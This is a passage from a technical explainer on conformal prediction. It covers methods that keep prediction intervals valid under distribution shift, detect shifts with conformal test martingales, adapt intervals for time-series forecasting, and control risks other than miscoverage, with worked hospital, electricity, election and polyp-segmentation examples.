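Here dᵢ is the *total variation distance* between the joint distribution of the residuals and the joint distribution after calibration case i and the new case trade places. This distance is the largest difference between an event's probabilities under the two distributions. If the data are exchangeable, dᵢ is zero. The user fixes the weights wᵢ, between 0 and 1, before seeing the data, typically giving older cases less weight. Setting all the weights to 1 gives ordinary conformal prediction, so the formula applies to that too.

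If the cases are independent, dᵢ is at most 2tᵢ − tᵢ², where tᵢ is the distance between the distribution of case i's residual and that of the new case's residual. Suppose a hospital has 500 calibration cases from this year, which match its new patients, and 500 from last year, for which tᵢ is 0.1 and dᵢ is therefore at most 0.19. With equal weights, the loss of coverage is at most 500 × 0.19/1,001, or 9.5 percentage points, so with a 90% target, coverage is guaranteed to be at least 80.5%. If last year's cases get a weight of 0.2 and this year's keep a weight of 1, the loss is at most 3.2 points.

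This limit is cautious, because with this many cases, half of them at a distance of 0.1, the actual loss with equal weights could hardly be much more than 5 points. A hospital would also need new labelled cases to estimate how different the residuals are before it could calculate the limit. The formula is more useful for explaining why small changes reduce coverage only slightly and why it can help to give older data less weight.

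The version based on residuals also shows that many changes in the population don't affect coverage. If patients' postcodes change but the model ignores postcodes, the inputs may look very different while the residuals keep the same distribution.

These fixed weights can reduce the loss of coverage from an unknown change, but only if some of the calibration cases still resemble the new ones. Barber and colleagues show that fixed weights do not lower the guaranteed coverage if the data turn out to be exchangeable. The weights for covariate shift can fully correct a large change, provided that the change is a covariate shift and the weights are accurate.

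### Allowing for the worst case

A user who can't identify the change in advance can set a limit on its size and widen the prediction sets enough for the worst change within that limit. *Conformal Prediction under Levy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts* (2025) uses two limits: the scores of most cases may move by up to η, and a share ρ may change in any way. For example, a hospital might allow for every operation to take up to two minutes longer than before, relative to its forecast, and for an unforeseen problem to affect up to 3% of operations.

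*A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) restates the corrected threshold. With n calibration scores, it is the quantile of the scores at the level

1 − α + ρ + (2 + ρ − α)/n,

plus η. With 1,000 cases, α = 0.1 and ρ = 0.03, the hospital takes the 93.2% quantile instead of the 90% one and adds two minutes. Local changes therefore only widen the interval by a fixed amount, while the share ρ uses up part of the accepted misses. If ρ were 0.1, the required level would be above 100% and the sets would contain every answer.

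The guarantee depends on the two limits being right, and the calibration data don't show what they should be. Limits loose enough to be safe can easily make the intervals too wide to use.

*Wasserstein-regularized Conformal Prediction under General Distribution Shift* (Xu, Xie and Chen, 2025) presents a method meant to avoid this drawback by separating the effects of covariate shift and concept shift. The method weights the cases to correct for covariate shift and trains the model's internal representation to reduce the remaining difference between score distributions. On six data sets, it reduced the gap between target and actual coverage to 3.2% and gave prediction sets 37% smaller on average than a worst-case approach. A user who can tolerate a small shortfall in coverage might prefer this method, but it requires changing the model's training, whereas the other corrections work with any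 finished model.

### Detecting a change after release

A hospital also needs to know when its patient population has changed. A *conformal test martingale* detects such changes by betting against exchangeability. It ranks the score of each new labelled case against the earlier scores and computes a *conformal p-value*, roughly the share of scores at least as large as the new one. If the cases are exchangeable and the test breaks ties at random, these p-values are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1.

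The monitor starts with a capital of 1 and multiplies it after each case by

1 + ε(p − 0.5),

where ε is −1 to bet on small p-values, 1 to bet on large ones and 0 to make no bet. With evenly spread p-values, the average factor is exactly 1, so no strategy can expect to make money. If the model's errors grow after a change, small p-values become more common. With ε = −1, a p-value of 0.1 multiplies the capital by 1.4, and 14 of them in a row would turn 1 into 111.

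If the data are exchangeable, the chance that the capital ever reaches c is at most 1/c (Ville's inequality). A hospital that sets its alarm at 100 therefore has at most a 1% chance of ever getting a false alarm, even if it checks the monitor after every patient for years. Repeating an ordinary statistical test this way raises its error rate above the stated level.

Vovk, Petej and colleagues (2021), in *Retrain or not retrain*, tested the method on a model that predicts wine quality. They trained and calibrated it on white wines and then switched to red ones. Their strategy, the Simple Jumper, divides the capital equally among the three bets and redistributes 1% of it at each step. These are the median numbers of red wines before an alarm at 100, over 1,000 simulations:

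| Score | Random forest | Neural network | Support vector regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed error | 70 | 55 | 156 |
| Absolute error | 222 | 88 | 720 |

The signed error, which is the true value minus the forecast, probably works faster because it also shows when errors mostly go in one direction. A monitor that ignored quality and used only the distance from each wine's measurements to the nearest training example needed only 29 wines. This kind of monitor doesn't need true answers, which may take weeks to arrive in a hospital, but it can't detect a pure concept shift.

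The simple alarm becomes slower over time because its capital gradually shrinks while nothing changes, and after a change the capital must first recover. Vovk and colleagues therefore also compare the current capital with its earlier values. The *CUSUM* procedure uses the largest ratio of current to earlier capital, and the *Shiryaev–Roberts* procedure adds up all the ratios. The guarantee is weaker, because false alarms will eventually happen. With a threshold of 10,000, the average wait for a false alarm is at least 10,000 cases.

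*Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) describes another way a monitor can miss a change in the population. If the population changed before release and monitoring starts at release, the deployed cases are exchangeable with one another, so the monitor's capital doesn't grow. Vovk and colleagues avoid this by running the monitor on the calibration cases first.

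### Telling harmful changes from harmless ones

An alarm shows that something has changed but not whether coverage has fallen. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) compares eight classification tasks on supply-chain data before and during the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic. Coverage fell by less than 1% in some tasks and by more than 70% in others. Standard shift detectors flagged all eight, but their readings had a correlation of at most 0.19 with the loss of coverage. The paper suggests checking in advance how heavily a model depends on its most important input, though eight tasks are too few to establish that heavy dependence reliably predicts a loss of coverage.

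Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025), in *WATCH*, reduce unnecessary alarms by betting against a weaker assumption than exchangeability. Their main monitor uses weighted p-values, so its capital should grow only if the relation of answer to input has changed or the estimated weights are wrong. Another monitor uses only the inputs. When it detects a change, the system begins estimating weights and adjusting the prediction sets. The combination of alarms suggests a cause:

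| Input monitor | Main monitor | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | No alarm | Covariate shift that weighting can correct |
| Alarm | Alarm | Covariate shift too severe for weighting |
| No alarm | Alarm | Concept shift |

Two alarms could also mean that both kinds of shift happened together, so the diagnosis is a starting point for an investigation.

In an experiment on medical spending, Prinster and colleagues changed the mix of people after 500 of 3,000 test cases. The change was harmless, and coverage with ordinary conformal prediction rose. An ordinary martingale still raised an alarm, but the weighted martingale didn't, and the weighted intervals became narrower.

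They also tested concept shifts on three data sets. The weighted martingale raised an alarm after an average of 116, 190 and 173 cases. Tracking the rate of misses directly, with the same 1% limit on false alarms, took 537, 603 and 803 cases. Most of this advantage disappeared when they allowed occasional false alarms, with averages of 102, 156 and 143 cases for the weighted method and 111, 154 and 193 for direct tracking. A hospital that can accept an occasional false alarm could therefore monitor its misses instead, which takes much more computation but is easier to explain to doctors.

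The original theorem for WATCH was wrong. Prinster and colleagues have since added the condition that new cases may depend on which cases came before but not on their order. Without this condition, the p-values may not be independent and the limit on false alarms may fail. The condition holds under the covariate-shift assumption that the monitor tests, so the correction doesn't affect the experiments.

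### Responding to an alarm

The hospital should first look for faults in the data, such as a missing input, a changed unit or a new scanner. In the kidney study, a simple list of missing inputs would have shown the main problem before any patient got a prediction. Until the hospital finds the cause, it should stop relying on the stated coverage, and doctors should review single-answer sets as well as uncertain ones.

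Correcting for a change also requires knowing when it began, because cases from before then should be removed from the calibration set or given less weight. An alarm comes some time after the change begins, so the starting point has to be estimated. *Distribution-free changepoint localization after sequential change detection* (2026) gives a confidence set for the starting point and demonstrates it on the same switch from white to red wine.

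If only the mix of inputs or classes has changed, weighting may be enough. Otherwise the hospital should label a fresh sample of cases and recalibrate on it. This restores the guarantee after any kind of shift, including concept shift, as long as later patients resemble the fresh sample. If the population keeps changing, the hospital can instead adjust the threshold as each true answer arrives.

Recalibration can't restore the model's accuracy, however. If the kidney models were no better than guessing in Boston, the best single answer for everyone would be "no disease", which is right for 76.3% of patients. Reaching 90% coverage would require giving at least 58% of patients a set containing both answers. Such sets would reflect the uncertainty but be of little use to a doctor, so the hospital would have to retrain the model on local patients or stop using it.

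## Forecasting when data arrive over time

Records that arrive in time order are rarely exchangeable. Suppose a hospital forecasts each evening how many emergency patients will arrive the next day. Admissions rise every winter, so the errors may be larger in January than in July. Errors also come in runs. If a flu outbreak makes today's forecast 30 patients too low, tomorrow's will probably be too low as well. Shuffling the days would remove both patterns, so the rank argument behind split conformal prediction no longer applies.

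When successive forecast errors are strongly correlated, coverage can fall below its target even if the series has no trend or seasonality. In *Adaptive Conformal Predictions for Time Series*, Zaffran and colleagues (2022) simulated a forecaster whose error at each step was 0.99 times the previous error plus a small random change. They calibrated ordinary conformal intervals on the most recent errors, with a 90% target. Over the next 500 steps, the intervals contained only 72.6% of the true values, and many of the misses were consecutive.

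Angelopoulos, Candès and Tibshirani (2023) point out in *Conformal PID Control for Time Series Prediction* that, without assumptions about the series, no method can guarantee 90% coverage on each day unless its intervals are infinitely wide. Many time-series methods therefore aim for about 90% of their intervals to contain the true value over the long run. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes this as a weaker guarantee, because coverage holds only on average over the stream of data.

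### Adaptive conformal inference

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, proposed changing the miscoverage level after every observation. If αₜ is the level on day t, the interval uses the 1 − αₜ quantile of recent scores as its threshold. Once the true answer arrives, the next level is

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ),

where errₜ is 1 if the interval missed and 0 if it didn't. The step size γ controls how strongly the method reacts.

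Take α = 0.1 and γ = 0.05. A miss moves the level from 0.1 to 0.1 + 0.05 × (0.1 − 1) = 0.055, and a hit moves it to 0.105. If the hospital's recent errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10 patients, the intervals change as follows:

| Results so far | Level | Margin either side of the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.100 | 16.4 patients |
| One hit | 0.105 | 16.2 patients |
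| One miss | 0.055 | 19.2 patients |
| Two misses | 0.010 | 25.8 patients |
| Three misses | −0.035 | Infinite |

A miss lowers the level by 0.045 and a hit raises it by 0.005, so nine hits cancel one miss. The level therefore stays steady only if about one interval in ten misses.

The proof of the long-run guarantee needs no probability theory. If the level falls below 0, the interval contains every number, so the next result is a hit and the level rises. If the level goes above 1, the set is empty, so the next result is a miss and the level falls. The level therefore always stays between −γ and 1 + γ. Adding up the updates over T days shows that the total change in the level is γ times the difference between αT and the number of misses. Since the total change is limited, so is that difference:

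|misses/T − α| ≤ (max{α₁, 1 − α₁} + γ)/(γT).

After 500 days in the example, the right-hand side is 0.95/25 = 0.038, so the miss rate is between 6.2% and 13.8%.

The same argument gives a tighter limit on undercoverage. The level starts at 0.1 and can fall by at most 0.15, which allows at most 0.15/0.05 = 3 more misses than the 50 expected in 500 days. It can rise by at most 0.95, which allows at most 19 fewer. The number of misses is therefore between 31 and 53, even if an adversary chooses the data.

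Gibbs and Candès tested the method on the daily volatility of 12 stocks, using a standard financial model that they refitted to the previous 1,250 trading days. They measured coverage in two-year windows. For the mortgage company Fannie Mae, coverage with a fixed level fell far below the 90% target during the 2008 financial crisis, while coverage with the adaptive level stayed within the range expected from chance. Their main results show four stocks that they chose because the fixed level clearly failed on them, but they report that the adaptive method did well on all 12.

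### What the long-run guarantee leaves open

The bound applies only to how often the intervals miss, regardless of their size. Like marginal coverage, it can hold for useless sets, such as infinite intervals with an occasional empty set.

Adaptive conformal inference can come close to this. In the example above, three misses in a row lead to seven infinite intervals, because each hit raises the level by only 0.005. When Angelopoulos and colleagues forecast Amazon's daily share price with γ = 0.1, coverage stayed very close to 90%, but the method often returned infinite intervals. A developer can cap the width, but then the guarantee no longer holds.

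The bound also allows misses to cluster. The hospital's forecasts could miss on 36 days in one winter and on no other day that year, and annual coverage would still be about 90%. The intervals would then be of little use to a manager planning winter staffing. Coverage figures for each season or month, and separate figures for the busiest days, would therefore help anyone judging a long-run claim.

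The method also depends on learning outcomes quickly. It suits forecasts of admissions or electricity prices, which become known within a day, but not a cancer prognosis whose outcome takes five years to learn.

### Choosing the step size

A small γ avoids infinite intervals but adapts slowly. Gibbs and Candès used 0.005 in their tests. With that value, it would take 23 misses in a row to produce an infinite interval in the hospital example. However, their bound is 0.362 after 500 days, which is too loose to be of much use. Reducing it to 0.038 would take about 4,760 days, or 19 years of stock trading. The tighter one-sided limit is more useful because it guarantees a miss rate below 14.3% after 500 days.

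Adapting widens the intervals unnecessarily when there is nothing to adapt to. Zaffran and colleagues calculated that for independent normal errors and a 99% target, setting γ = 0.05 makes the intervals 3.4% wider on average than keeping the level fixed. They also found that a positive γ can make the intervals narrower when errors are correlated over time. The best value was highest for moderately strong correlation and lower for very strong correlation, so there's no simple rule for setting γ.

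In simulations, coverage fell below the target when γ was repeatedly set to whichever value had so far given the narrowest intervals with adequate coverage, because a value's good record may be due to chance. Zaffran and colleagues instead introduced *AgACI*, which runs the method with many values of γ at once and takes a weighted average of the resulting intervals, giving more weight to values whose upper and lower limits have performed well. In their main comparison, its coverage was at least 89.8% for a 90% target, though they left open whether the long-run guarantee still holds.

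Gibbs and Candès later developed a similar method, DtACI. It combines the miscoverage levels, whereas AgACI combines the upper and lower limits separately (*Adaptive probabilistic forecasting of French electricity spot prices*, 2024).

### Ensemble methods

Xu and Xie (2020) took a different approach in *Conformal prediction for time series*. Their method, *EnbPI*, keeps the target level fixed and updates the errors used for calibration. It works as follows:

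1. Draw many random samples of the training days, with replacement, and train a model on each.
2. For each training day, average the forecasts of the models whose samples left that day out, and record the error.
3. Forecast a new day by averaging all the models, and set the interval from the quantiles of the recorded errors.
4. As true answers arrive, replace the oldest errors with new ones. The models don't need retraining.

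The method uses every day for both training and calibration, as the jackknife+ does, which helps when the series is short. The theory is weaker, however, because Xu and Xie prove only that coverage approaches the target as data accumulate, and only under additional assumptions. *Sequential Predictive Conformal Inference for Time Series* (2022) calls these assumptions strong, because they require the true values to equal a fixed function of the inputs plus noise, and the model to learn that function more and more accurately.

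That later paper introduced a successor, *SPCI*, which forecasts the quantiles of the next error from the recent ones. EnbPI treats the recorded errors as an unordered collection, so it can't use the correlation between successive errors to narrow its intervals. If the errors are normal and each day's error has a correlation of 0.9 with the previous day's, knowing yesterday's error reduces the standard deviation of today's to √(1 − 0.9²), or 44% of its original value, so an interval that used this information could be less than half as wide.

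Zaffran and colleagues found that EnbPI's coverage depended heavily on the type of noise. When a random shock affected only the next error, coverage was adequate and the intervals were the narrowest of any method they tried. When shocks faded over many steps, coverage fell below the target. EnbPI therefore seems best suited to short series whose errors show little pattern, especially if retraining takes a lot of computation. SPCI makes more sense when the errors clearly come in runs and there are enough errors to learn the pattern.

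### Conformal PID control

Angelopoulos and colleagues borrowed their method from engineering. A proportional–integral–derivative (PID) controller, such as one that regulates an oven's temperature, makes corrections based on the current error, the accumulated error and the expected change. *Conformal PID control* applies the same three corrections to the threshold.

The first adjusts the threshold directly:

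qₜ₊₁ = qₜ + η(errₜ − α).

With η = 10 patients and α = 0.1, a miss adds 9 patients to the margin and a hit subtracts 1. Starting from 16.4 patients, three misses in a row give a margin of 43.4, whereas adaptive conformal inference with γ = 0.05 would have given an infinite one. If no score is larger than b, the miss rate over T days is within (b + η)/(ηT) of α. For errors of at most 100 patients, the bound is 110/5,000 = 0.022 after 500 days. The user doesn't need to know b to run the method. Angelopoulos and colleagues usually set η to a tenth of the largest recent score.

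The second correction depends on the total number of misses so far and grows sharply if that total moves far from its target. This stabilizes coverage when η is too small. The third comes from a *scorecaster*, a separate model that forecasts the next score. If the hospital's forecasts are always worse on Mondays, the scorecaster can widen Monday's interval in advance, whereas the other corrections react only after a miss.

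Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the full method on past forecasts of weekly COVID-19 deaths in California, made four weeks ahead. The forecasts came from an ensemble that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used in its official communications. During the winter wave of 2020–21, the ensemble's 80% intervals missed in 8 weeks out of 10, and the corrected intervals missed in 3. The improvement came largely from the scorecaster. Most states had their winter wave at about the same time, so errors in other states helped to predict the errors in California.

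A scorecaster can also make the intervals worse. If the errors have no predictable pattern, its forecasts only add noise, as happened in some of the tests on Amazon's share price. Angelopoulos and colleagues recommend designing the scorecaster as carefully as the main forecasting model. When there is no clear pattern, such as a daily cycle, it is probably better to use only the first two corrections.

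*Efficient conformal prediction intervals for time series* (Liu, Kang and colleagues, 2026) compares these methods in simulations and on hourly bicycle hire data from Washington, DC. It also introduces *PID-Expert*, which runs 343 PID controllers with different settings and averages their thresholds, giving more weight to controllers with narrow intervals and few misses. The target coverage was 90%, and overall coverage was between 89% and 91% in every case below.

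| | DtACI | AgACI | Conformal PID | PID-Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Width, stable simulation | 3.30 | 3.30 | 3.41 | 3.34 |
| Width, simulation with abrupt changes | 4.53 | 4.44 | 4.26 | 4.17 |
| Lowest coverage over 500 steps, abrupt changes | 86.1% | 84.8% | 88.8% | 87.3% |
| Width, bicycle hire, simple forecast | 881 | 899 | 911 | 867 |
| Width, bicycle hire, neural network | 334 | 349 | 355 | 332 |

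The two methods based on adaptive conformal inference gave the narrowest intervals when nothing changed. After abrupt changes, the PID methods had narrower intervals and smaller temporary losses of coverage.

On the bicycle data, the forecasting model affected interval width far more than the conformal method did. Replacing the simple forecast, which extends the latest value along a trend, with a neural network made the intervals about 60% narrower. Changing the conformal method altered their width by at most 7%. A team with limited time should probably improve its forecasts first.

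### Forecasting several steps ahead

A hospital may need forecasts for each of the next seven days. Errors are usually larger for days further ahead, so a threshold calibrated on next-day errors would be too low for the seventh day. The simplest solution is to calibrate a separate threshold for each of the seven days, using past forecasts made the same number of days ahead.

Feedback also takes longer when the hospital forecasts further ahead. It learns whether a seven-day forecast missed only after seven days, and by then it has issued six more. If admissions suddenly change, all of those forecasts may miss because the hospital issued them before the first correction. Adaptive methods therefore respond more slowly to a change at longer forecast horizons, even with the same step size.

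Errors in forecasts made several days ahead tend to come in runs, even if the model is as good as possible, because two seven-day forecasts issued one day apart share six days of unforeseen events. A method that uses patterns in the errors is therefore often more helpful for these forecasts than for next-day ones.

Coverage at each time step differs from coverage of the whole path. A battery operator who plans when to charge and discharge needs the prices for all 24 hours of the next day. If each hourly interval has 90% coverage and misses are independent, all 24 intervals contain the actual price on only about 8% of days (0.9²⁴). Misses tend to cluster, so the real figure would be higher, but it could still be far below 90%.

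To cover the whole path, the operator can divide the 10% miscoverage equally among the 24 hours, which allows each hour about 0.4%. Even if the days are exchangeable, finite intervals would then require at least 239 calibration days, and the intervals would be very wide. PID-Expert forecasts only one step ahead, but Liu and colleagues point to methods designed for several steps, including those of Stankeviciute and colleagues (2021) and of Wang and Hyndman (2024).

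### Tests on electricity prices

Electricity prices are a demanding test because they have daily and seasonal patterns as well as sudden spikes. Zaffran and colleagues used French prices from 2016 to 2019. Prices averaged about €40 per megawatt-hour in 2019 but had reached €800 in autumn 2016. On each day of 2019, they forecast the next day's 24 hourly prices, using a separate random forest for each hour.

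Ordinary split conformal prediction had coverage above its 90% target because the calibration data included earlier spikes that were less common in 2019. Regular recalibration reduced the excess. Adaptive conformal inference gave the narrowest intervals with adequate coverage, at both γ = 0.01 and γ = 0.05. AgACI had slightly wider intervals, and EnbPI had coverage above the target. Since coverage was already high enough, adapting helped by narrowing the intervals.

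In a more recent comparison, *Tail reliability in probabilistic electricity price forecasts*, Agrawal and O'Sullivan (2026) tested whether conformal prediction covers the prices that matter most. They used 90% intervals for British next-day prices throughout 2025. The price exceeded £200 per megawatt-hour in 52 hours that year, or 0.6% of the total, and peaked at £620. A forecast could miss all of those hours with almost no effect on its overall coverage.

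This nearly happened with a standard linear model. Its overall coverage was 89.3%, closer to the target than any other model compared, but it covered only 6% of the hours above £200. A neural network covered 12% of them. After conformal recalibration on errors from the most recent 60 days, the network's overall coverage was close to 90%, but it still covered only 19% of those hours.

The recalibration moved the upper limit by the same amount for every hour of the day, which corrects the average but doesn't indicate when a spike is likely. A random forest did much better, covering 71% of the expensive hours, because it builds its forecasts from actual past prices, including earlier spikes. However, it can't forecast a price higher than any in its training data. Combining the network, the forest and the linear model covered 65% of the expensive hours without making the intervals wider on average.

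Even an ideal forecast might cover less than 90% of these hours, because a 90% interval may miss one hour in ten, and the misses will include many extreme prices. Judging forecasts only by hours that turned out to be extreme can also favour a model that always predicts very high prices. Agrawal and O'Sullivan reduced this problem by fixing the £200 threshold in advance and also reporting overall accuracy. They applied the conformal correction only to the neural network, so a different score or separate corrections for risky hours might still work better.

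Other studies show that conformal prediction can correct poor average coverage in this market. Agrawal and O'Sullivan cite work by Jensen and colleagues that raised the coverage of three forecasts from 52%, 55% and 72% to the 90% target. Kath and Ziel achieved coverage between 89.5% and 90.3% on Nordic prices from 2013, where a method that combines forecasts by quantile regression reached 80.9%. The conformal intervals were wider, as expected. A trader whose intervals miss too often on average can therefore reasonably start with recalibration, but one who is mainly worried about price spikes needs a better model of the spikes.

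### The Washington Post's election-night model

On the night of a US election, counties finish counting at different times, and the order is not random. A newsroom wants to estimate the final result in each state while many votes are still uncounted, and to tell its readers how uncertain the estimate is.

*Predicting Elections using Live Data at The Washington Post* (Bronner, Johri and Bowers, 2019) describes the newspaper's first live model, which it ran for Virginia's state elections in 2019. The model forecast turnout and did not use conformal prediction. It assumed normally distributed errors and estimated the correlations between about 2,000 precincts from at most four comparable elections. Its target was 95% coverage, but when 75% of precincts had reported, coverage was 86% for the House of Delegates and 81% for the state Senate. Bronner and colleagues suspect that the order of reporting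 was partly responsible, because rural precincts reported first and turnout was probably unusually high in the cities.

For 2020 the newspaper adopted conformalized quantile regression. The model produced a calibrated interval for each county, then combined the counties using a normal distribution in which every pair of errors had the same correlation. In *Election modeling in 2024*, Cherian, Bronner and Candès describe this model as unstable and present a replacement. They also show that counties' votes changed in a different pattern from 2012 to 2016 than from 2008 to 2012. Errors from a past election are therefore a poor calibration set, and the 2024 model instead calibrates on counties that have already reported on election night.

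For each unfinished county, the 2024 design forecasts the margin (Democratic votes minus Republican votes, as a share of their total) and turnout relative to the previous election. Suppose the model predicts 10% higher turnout and a Democratic lead of 20 points in a county that had 100,000 votes last time, and 10% lower turnout and a Republican lead of 30 points in a county that had 50,000. The Democrats would then win the first county by 22,000 votes and lose the second by 13,500, giving them a combined lead of 8,500 out of 155,000, or 5.5 points.

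These forecasts come from ridge regression, with inputs that include the county's previous margin, racial composition and education level. Cherian and colleagues chose a simple model partly because the model matters most early in the night, when only about 250 counties have finished. The incoming data also often contain errors then, so the team needed good tools for spotting outliers.

For counties that have counted most of their votes, a second forecast starts from the current margin and corrects it for the votes still to come. In some states, late votes tend to favour one party, and the model estimates this shift from other counties in the same state. The model averages the two forecasts, giving more weight to the more accurate one. If the first has a standard deviation of 4 points and the second has a standard deviation of 1 point, the second gets 16/17 of the weight.

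The intervals come from a combination of conformal prediction and the *bootstrap*, a method that estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the data:

1. Compute the error for each finished county using a model fitted without that county.
2. Apply the group-wise conformal method of Gibbs, Cherian and Candès to these errors at every level from 1% to 99%. This gives an estimated distribution of errors for each group of counties. The groups are ones whose errors have differed in size in the past.
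3. Convert each finished county's error into its percentile within that distribution.
4. Resample the percentiles many times to create artificial sets of results, and refit the forecasting model to each one.
5. Draw new errors for the unfinished counties from the conformal distributions, and calculate how far each refitted model's forecast for the state is from the simulated result.
6. Add the 5% and 95% quantiles of these differences to the actual forecast to get a 90% interval.

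Cherian and colleagues state their target as *approximately* 90% coverage. The conformal theorem guarantees coverage for a single exchangeable case in a chosen group, but a state's result combines many counties, and the bootstrap used to turn county uncertainty into state uncertainty is an approximation. The finished counties are also not a random sample of all counties, although calibrating by group should reduce that problem.

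The design also assumes that the counties' errors would be independent if the model were fitted to the complete results. Errors may differ in size between counties, but knowing one county's error must not help predict another's. For example, a state might have 50 equally large unfinished counties, each with an error standard deviation of 4 points. If the errors are independent, their average has a standard deviation of 0.57 points and a 90% interval of about ±0.9 points. If each pair of errors has a correlation of only 0.2, the standard deviation of the average is 1.86 points, and the same interval would contain the true result only about 38% of the time.

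The model partly accounts for this. It includes race and education, so a national swing among voters without a degree would mostly show up in the forecasts and not in the errors. Refitting the model in step 4 also captures uncertainty in the fitted coefficients, which all the counties share. But a local scandal or a storm could shift votes in neighbouring counties together in a way the inputs don't explain. The independence assumption needs checking more than any other part of the design.

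Cherian and colleagues describe the model's design and give examples of its forecast errors on Florida's 2020 results, but do not report coverage for its 90% intervals. A check like the one for 2019 would count how many states' final margins fell inside their intervals at each stage of the night. This would still be limited evidence, because a shared error could put many states' margins outside their intervals at once. Fifty states on one night are much less informative than 50 independent forecasts, so a convincing check would need several elections.

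### Use in energy, weather and epidemic forecasting

The Post's model is unusual because a newsroom helped build it for its own election coverage. Most evidence from other fields comes from tests on past data.

Energy has far more of these tests than any other field. *The Evolution of Probabilistic Price Forecasting Techniques* (2025) reports that researchers have widely applied conformal prediction to next-day electricity prices, while its role in real-time markets is still emerging. Three of the researchers who wrote the 2022 comparison on French prices worked at the research division of Électricité de France, the French power company, and the 2024 study of French prices examined conformal methods "with an operational lens". This shows serious interest from a large producer, but not that the company uses these methods to trade or to schedule power stations.

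Conformal prediction is at an earlier stage in weather forecasting. Mortier, Decancq and colleagues (2025), in *Valid Prediction Intervals for Weather Forecasting with Conformal Prediction*, explain that standard methods don't fit weather data because nearby places and successive days resemble each other. They add that methods adapted to such data can require heavy computation or frequent recalibration, or guarantee coverage only as the amount of data approaches infinity. George, Janjic and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification via conformal prediction in data assimilation*, compared three standard variants on a toy model of convection, the rising of warm air that produces storms. Both are short conference abstracts, and neither describes use by a weather service. Forecasters already have a strong alternative in ensembles, which are repeated runs of a weather model from slightly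 different starting conditions.

The COVID-19 test shows what recalibration might have achieved. The CDC used the ensemble's original intervals in its communications, and Angelopoulos and colleagues applied their correction afterwards. They suggest that a health agency could apply such a correction to forecasts from outside groups, since the agency may have more detailed data than the forecasters.

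Conformal forecasting software is much easier to find than documented examples of its use. Zaffran and colleagues, Angelopoulos and colleagues, and Liu and colleagues all published code for their methods. General forecasting libraries such as Nixtla's StatsForecast, Darts and sktime also offer conformal intervals, so a developer can add them to an existing forecast with little work.

A library's "conformal" option may not adapt to change, however. The developer should check whether the software updates its thresholds as new outcomes arrive and whether it calibrates each forecast distance separately. The best test is to run the method on past data in order, making each forecast with only the data available at the time. For the hospital, this would mean forecasting every day of the last two years, then counting the misses in each month and on the busiest days.

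## Controlling errors other than a missed answer

Coverage counts only hits and misses, which is too crude for many tasks. Suppose a model gives each pixel in a scan a probability of being tumour, and a hospital marks every pixel whose probability is above a cutoff. If a marking is a hit only when it contains the whole tumour, missing 1 of 5,000 tumour pixels counts the same as missing all of them. To reach 90% coverage, the hospital might have to lower the cutoff until the marking includes a lot of healthy tissue. The share of the tumour missed is a more useful measure.

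In *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets*, Bates, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2021) found a similar problem with photographs that contain several kinds of object. A conformal method designed to list every object in 90% of photographs gave larger sets than one designed to list 90% of the objects on average.

A *loss* is a number that measures how bad the output is for one case, and the *risk* is the average loss over future cases. *Risk control* means choosing a threshold that keeps the risk below a limit, α.

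### Conformal risk control

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, extend split conformal prediction to any bounded loss that never rises as the output becomes more cautious. Let λ be the setting that controls caution. In the tumour example, the hospital marks each pixel with a probability of at least 1 − λ, so a larger λ marks more pixels and the missed share of the tumour can only fall. If no loss can exceed B, and R(λ) is the average loss on n calibration cases, the method chooses the smallest λ for which

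n/(n + 1) × R(λ) + B/(n + 1) ≤ α.

The expected loss on a new case is then at most α. This guarantee requires that the calibration cases and the new case be exchangeable, and that the most cautious setting keep the loss at or below α for every case. Marking every pixel meets the second condition because it misses nothing.

With 99 calibration scans, B = 1 and α = 0.1, the condition is 0.99 × R(λ) + 0.01 ≤ 0.1, so the average loss can be at most 0.09/0.99 ≈ 0.0909. If λ = 0.6 misses 9.4% of the tumour on average and λ = 0.7 misses 9.0%, the hospital must use 0.7, even though both averages are below 10%. With 999 scans, the average could be as high as 0.0991.

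The extra term B/(n + 1) allows for the new scan, whose loss is unknown. If the hospital knew that loss too, it could choose the smallest setting, λ′, at which the average of all 100 losses is at most 0.1. Since the scans are exchangeable, the new one is equally likely to be any of the 100, so its expected loss at λ′ is at most 0.1. The method instead assumes the worst possible loss for the new scan, so it never chooses a setting smaller than λ′. The loss can't rise as λ grows, so the expected loss at the chosen setting is also at most 0.1.

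Ordinary coverage is the special case where the loss is 1 if the prediction set misses the true answer and 0 otherwise, and λ is the threshold for the nonconformity score. With 99 calibration cases, the losses may total at most 9, so at most nine scores may exceed the threshold. The threshold is therefore the 90th smallest score, as in split conformal prediction.

The method is also not very conservative. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that the risk is at least α − 2B/(n + 1), or 8% in the example, when the cases are independent and their losses don't jump at the same setting.

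### A test on polyps

Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the method on images of polyps, which are growths on the lining of the gut. They pooled 1,781 images from five public collections and used an existing model, PraNet, to give each pixel a probability. They calibrated on 1,000 images and tested on the other 781, repeating this for 1,000 random divisions of the data. They also tried three other tasks:

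| Task | Loss | Calibration cases | Limit | Average loss | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlining polyps | Share of polyp pixels missed | 1,000 | 10% | 9.87% | 1.14 points |
| Listing objects in photographs | Share of objects missed | 4,000 | 10% | 9.96% | 0.52 points |
| Classifying images | Distance from the truth in a tree of categories | 30,000 | 5% | 4.99% | 0.11 points |
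| Answering questions | Lack of word overlap with a correct answer | 2,500 | 30% | 29.96% | 1.50 points |

The averages are all just below their limits, as the theorem predicts. But if the polyp results follow a normal distribution, the missed share was above 10% in about 45% of the divisions. Some of that variation comes from the choice of test images and the rest from the calibration set. Conformal risk control has the same limitation as marginal coverage, because its guarantee also averages over calibration sets.

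### Choosing the loss

A system that misses 10% on average might miss the edges of every polyp, or it might miss one polyp in ten completely and outline the rest perfectly. A developer who considers the second system worse needs a loss that is higher on average for that system.

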